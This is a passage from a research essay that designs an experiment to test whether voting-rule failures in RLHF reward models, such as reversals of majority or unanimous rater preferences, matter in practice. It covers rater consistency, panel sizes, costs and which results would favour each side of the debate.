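The overall loss depends on all four. Suppose 2% of everyday prompts have a Borda–Condorcet split, half of these splits change the response users get, and each change reduces the value users could have had by 10%. The average loss is then 0.1%. If 20% of contested prompts have a split and 80% of those splits change the response, the same 10% reduction gives an average loss of 1.6% on contested prompts. The loss can also be negative if the overruled majority had only weak preferences.

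Measuring the share of prompts where a different voting rule would have led to a different response, and the loss on those prompts, would settle the question.

### The test step by step

1. Sample prompts from real use and, separately, from topics on which people disagree.
2. Sample at least four responses to each prompt from the model that the developer is about to train.
3. Have many raters rank the same responses, and ask some of them again later.
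4. Fit a reward model in the usual way, keeping back some prompts entirely and some raters on the other prompts.
5. Count how often the reward model reverses the unanimous and majority verdicts that it wasn't trained on.
6. Train policies on ordinary votes, on majority verdicts and on rankings from a rule that satisfies both axioms.
7. Have new raters compare the policies' responses on prompts where they differ.

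It is hard to use realistic prompts and also have many people rate the responses to each one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, asked participants to extract 100 recent queries from their own ChatGPT accounts and then judge responses to some of them. These prompts are very realistic, but each came from only one person. A study could ask people to donate queries that others might also have, and give more weight to raters who say they would be likely to ask them.

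The responses should come from the model itself, because responses written to cover a range of opinions, like most of CoVal's, produce more disagreement than users would encounter. The researchers should also add some pairs that differ in one vital detail, such as a bug in a program, because shared parameters are most likely to cause unanimity failures on such pairs.

The policies being compared should also have moved equally far from the reference policy. Majority verdicts omit how close a vote was, so they can produce larger score gaps than individual votes do. With the same β, a policy trained on majority verdicts could then move further from the reference policy for reasons unrelated to which response ranks first. Each method needs several training runs, because two runs of the same method will differ somewhat by chance.

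To test the reply that each comparison has only one rater, the researchers could train one more policy on a single randomly chosen label for each pair. If the reward model still ranks responses by the whole panel's Borda scores, it is pooling labels across prompts, and having one rater per comparison offers little protection against voting-theory failures.

### Separating aggregation from other errors

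A reward model can reverse a majority verdict because the voting rule favours a compromise, because its features can't represent what people care about, because it has too little data, or because the labels are unreliable. Four fits on the same prompts can help separate these causes:

| Scores | Labels | What the reversals reflect |
|---|---|---|
| One free score per response | All raters | The voting rule |
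| Reward model | One consistent rater | The model's limits and the amount of data |
| Reward model | The same rater, with some labels flipped at random | The above, plus unreliable labels |
| Reward model | All raters | All of these, plus real disagreement |

When rankings are complete and every pair has equal weight, free scores never reverse a unanimous preference, so any reversal of a majority in the first fit comes from Borda's rule. Free scores exist only for responses in the data, so the researchers have to compare the four fits on the training prompts, using the held-out raters for the panel's verdicts. They can test only the reward models on new prompts.

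The one-rater fit is necessary because Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a limited reward model can reverse a preference even when all raters agree. In this fit, a reversal means that the model orders two responses opposite to the rater. At three minutes per prompt, one person could rank the responses to 1,500 prompts in 75 hours. Fitting several people separately would be better, since one person's taste may be unusually easy to learn. Each fit should use the same number of labels, and repeating each one on a quarter and a half of its data would show whether more data would remove the errors.

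Suppose the reward model trained on all raters reverses 2.2% of unanimous preferences, the rate that *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* found for a linear reward. If the fit with flipped labels reverses 2% of that rater's preferences, almost all of the failures are ordinary model error. If it reverses only 0.2%, disagreement among raters causes most of the failures.

The same paper reports a simulation close to this control. The researchers generated 50 responses with 25 random features and a reference ranking that a linear reward could represent. They then varied how far 11 simulated raters strayed from that ranking, starting from complete agreement. As disagreement grew, Bradley–Terry training fell further behind the method designed to order as many pairs correctly as possible. This suggests that disagreement causes some of the shortfall, although a language model's features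 may behave very differently from random ones.

### How consistent raters are

All this assumes that raters have stable preferences to violate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often don't, and that researchers should check whether they do before asking how to combine the labels. The paper draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot.

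In PRISM, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another with the same meaning. Across 281 ratings of equivalent pairs, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

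Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the result rather than averaging out. But the gap could also arise because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 look consistent, since their ratings have little room to differ. Removing raters also shrinks the panel, which alone can flip close verdicts. Removing the same number at random would show how much of the 18.6% comes from the smaller panel.

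These are scores for single items, whereas preference training mostly uses comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a more direct test, in which ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, that gap could be due to chance.

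If each person has a fixed preference and reports it with probability q, independently each time, two answers from the same person agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.68 gives q = 0.8, so one answer in five would be wrong. This error rate is probably too high, because some people may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides.

Different raters often agree with each other about as much as one rater agrees with their own earlier judgments. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. If all experts had the same preferences and reported them correctly 80% of the time, two would agree 68% of the time and all three 52% of the time. So nearly all the disagreement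 could in principle come from inconsistent raters. But the tasks used to measure the two kinds of agreement differ too much to conclude that it does, and the experts agreed more about law than about the arts, which suggests that some of their disagreement depends on the subject.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later relabelled some of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44, and their agreement with each other was about 0.32. This suggests that some of the disagreement between people was stable, but each person's labels also changed a lot between rounds. Some of that change may be due to learning, since they gained experience in between.

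Rater inconsistency affects the axioms in different ways. If every rater has the same chance of error on every pair, all the majority margins shrink by the same factor. When raters report their true preference 80% of the time (q = 0.8), a 60–40 majority becomes 56–44 and a unanimous preference becomes 80–20. In a large population, the majorities and the Borda order stay the same, so this kind of error can't create a split between them. But it hides almost all unanimity, because a panel of 17 would look unanimous on only 2% of the pairs on which everyone truly agreed.

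Unequal consistency can reverse a majority. Suppose 55% of people slightly prefer A and 45% strongly prefer B. When asked the same question twice, A's supporters give the same answer 59% of the time and B's supporters 74% of the time. By the same formula, they report their preferences correctly about 71% and 85% of the time, so only 46% of the labels favour A. A larger panel would confirm the wrong majority, but by repeating questions, researchers could find that A's supporters are less consistent and correct for it. That correction is debatable, since the uncorrected labels happen to give more weight to people who care more.

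*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar pairs of responses were, and its method shows how to collect repeat ratings. Raters saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, so always favouring one side of the screen wouldn't make them seem consistent. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to catch careless raters. Raters gave these pairs the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 cases.

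Repeat ratings can't show whether raters interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so their disagreement would look like a conflict of preferences when the instructions were unclear. The researchers should therefore also ask some raters to explain their choices.

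### How many raters and prompts

Large panels are necessary because small ones often get close majorities wrong:

| Split in the population | Chance that 17 raters find the majority | Raters needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 96% | 15 |
| 60–40 | 80% | about 65 |
| 55–45 | 66% | about 270 |
| 52–48 | 57% | about 1,700 |

The last column uses a normal approximation, in which a majority share p requires about 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)² raters. The formula assumes that each answer matches the rater's preference. If answers match only 80% of the time, a 55–45 split looks like 53–47, and the panel needs about 750 raters instead of 270.

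Not every prompt needs 270 raters. With four responses and complete rankings, Borda's rule can't overrule a majority of three quarters or more, so the researchers could start with 17 raters and add more only where the majorities are close. If each ranking takes three minutes and raters earn $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, asking 270 people about each of 1,500 prompts would cost about $280,000. If only a fifth of the prompts needed the larger panel, the cost would fall to about $71,000. The analysis would have to account for adding raters after seeing early results.

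Splits and cycles also appear by chance in small panels. To estimate how many, researchers can fit a Bradley–Terry model to each prompt's rankings, simulate panels of the same size from it, and count the splits and cycles that appear. The fitted population has none, so only an excess over the simulated count is evidence of real ones. Researchers could already do this with CoVal's public rankings.

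About 1,500 prompts are enough to estimate a violation rate of 1% to within half a percentage point either way. Ruling out rarer violations takes more prompts. If the true rate is v, the chance of seeing none in n independent profiles is (1 − v)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when v is about 3/n. Finding no violations in CoVal's 1,399 profiles would therefore still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.21%. Those profiles come from only 1,078 prompts, as Holliday and colleagues note, because raters ranked the responses to some prompts in two ways. Counting each prompt once raises the limit to 0.28%, which would be 2,800 conversations a day for a service that handles a million.

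Reversals of unanimous preferences may require the most data. Estimating a reversal rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 unanimous pairs. If a quarter of all pairs are unanimous, 2,000 prompts with four responses each would supply them. If only 2.8% are unanimous, which is the minimum for CoVal, it would take about 18,000 prompts. Using preferences that nearly all raters share would considerably reduce the number of prompts needed.

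### What new raters can show

New raters should compare responses only on prompts where the policies differ. Suppose two policies respond differently to 2% of prompts, and raters prefer one policy's responses to those prompts 55% of the time. About 780 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect that preference. If raters instead had to pick a winner on randomly chosen prompts, including those with identical responses, that policy would win only 50.1% of the time, and detecting the preference would take about two million comparisons.

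Researchers should look at individual prompts as well as averages. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers' and experts' judgments of the same response pairs in MultiPref. The two groups often disagreed about which response was better, but their labels ranked the six models in the same order. An average win rate could hide the effects of aggregation in the same way.

Human raters are hard to replace here. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model used as a judge agreed with users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%, even though both had access to the users' stored memories.

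Asking new raters which response they prefer can't show whether majority rule or Borda's rule is better, because the majority's favourite will win no matter how little its supporters care. Using win rates as the final score would assume that majorities should decide, which is one of the points in dispute.

Raters therefore also have to show how much the difference between responses matters to them. They could say whether a response is slightly or much better, or divide a fixed number of points among the prompts they care about most. Halpern and colleagues describe research suggesting that the time a person takes to choose also indicates how strong their preference is. Where possible, researchers should measure results directly, such as whether a student finds out about financial aid. They should report these measures separately for each group of users, because a small average loss can hide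 a large loss to a minority.

### Results that would favour each side

| Measurement | Supports the critics of RLHF | Supports its defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Splits on everyday prompts, beyond those expected by chance | Several percent | Well below 1% |
| Reversals of unanimous preferences | Much more common than in the one-rater fit | About as common as in the one-rater fit |
| Difference between policies trained with different rules | Larger than between two runs of the same method | No larger |
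| Value to the people affected | Lower under ordinary training | The same or higher under ordinary training |

The last two rows matter most. If changing the voting rule alters the policy no more than repeating the training with the same rule, the choice of rule has little practical importance, however many violations the reward model contains. If changing the rule alters many responses and ordinary training leaves people clearly worse off, the failures matter even if strict violations are rare.

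Mixed results are more likely. Splits could be rare on everyday prompts and common on contested ones. Developers could then keep ordinary training for most data and use large panels and an openly chosen rule for the rest. If majority reversals are common but people value the resulting compromises, that would support the reply that election axioms are the wrong test. If the one-rater fit often reverses unanimous preferences, developers would need a better reward model, since no voting rule could fix those reversals.

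The researchers should also decide in advance whether to measure the chance that a randomly chosen voter triggers a violation or the chance that a profile contains at least one voter who could. In simulations by Holliday and Pacuit, the first was roughly a tenth of the second. Both figures can be correct, so without an advance decision each side could pick the one that suits it.

Parts of this test already exist. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* counted reversals on real rankings but did not train a policy. Holliday and colleagues trained models on real profiles but did not have raters judge the outputs.

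Even the full test would not settle whether a rare violation discredits the whole rule. Researchers can test part of this question by having new raters judge the rule's choices on prompts where it violates no axiom. If the rule is misconceived, those choices should be worse too. But someone may still object to a rule that could ignore a preference everyone shares, even if it performed well on every prompt in the study. That objection is about what makes a procedure acceptable, so measuring the violation rate cannot answer it.
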